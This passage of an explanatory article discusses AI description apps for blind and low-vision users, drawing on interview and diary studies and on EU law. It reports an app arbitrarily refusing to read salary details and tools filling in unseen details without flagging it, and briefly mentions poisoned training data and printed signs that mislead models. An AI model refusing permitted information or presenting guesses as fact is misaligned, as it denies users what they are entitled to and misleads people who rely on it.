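Blind participants in these studies wanted honest answers but didn't want the app to withhold information. In Zhao and colleagues' interviews with 15 blind and low-vision people, one complained that an AI tool filled in what it couldn't see without indicating that it had. Another warned that "even a little bit of delay can be fatal". A participant in the diary study wanted the app to give its probable answer and mark it as uncertain. Another asked for "at least best-effort estimates with caveats" about details such as eye colour.

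Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues argue that refusals can create artificial barriers, especially to information that blind people may not want to ask a sighted person for. Their app read one participant's letter about salary payments in full but refused to read similar details for another, and neither response depended on what the user wanted. The survey respondent who opposed censoring captions took a similar view.

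But a confident false answer also reduces independence if it sends someone to the wrong door or leads them to take the wrong medicine. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard, who worked on Karamolegkou and colleagues' study, makes this argument in Hildebrandt's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (2026). He wants systems to signal uncertainty early enough for users to act on it.

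Attributing text and limiting dangerous actions take little of the user's time, so developers can reasonably keep them on for everyone. Second photos and human help are slower. Adding 15 seconds to each of 20 daily requests would take five minutes a day, compared with 15 seconds if the app used them for only one request. Users should be able to ask for stricter checks, which someone facing harassment might want, or for a quick answer with a clear warning. One participant in the diary study stopped checking answers as their trust grew, so an app may need to remind experienced users as well as beginners to check.

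### Duties under European Union law

As of December 2026, three EU laws affect some of these products, but none requires all the measures above. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead them. General description and caption apps are not on its list of high-risk uses, although software that forms part of certain regulated products, such as some medical devices, can count as high-risk. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The Act already requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct adversarial testing, but this duty doesn't apply to a small company that only builds an app with such a model.

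The Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected devices and software sold in the EU, including phone apps and smart glasses, but not medical devices. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, and give a first warning within 24 hours. It is unclear whether a printed sign that misleads a model would count as either. The Act's main requirements for secure design and updates apply from December 2027.

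The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 to phones, computers and their operating systems, and to services such as online shopping and consumer banking. It doesn't cover every assistive app, and it requires products and services to be accessible but not to resist manipulation. An online shop must make its buttons usable with a screen reader, but the Act doesn't clearly stop a separate AI browser from removing the buttons' labels.
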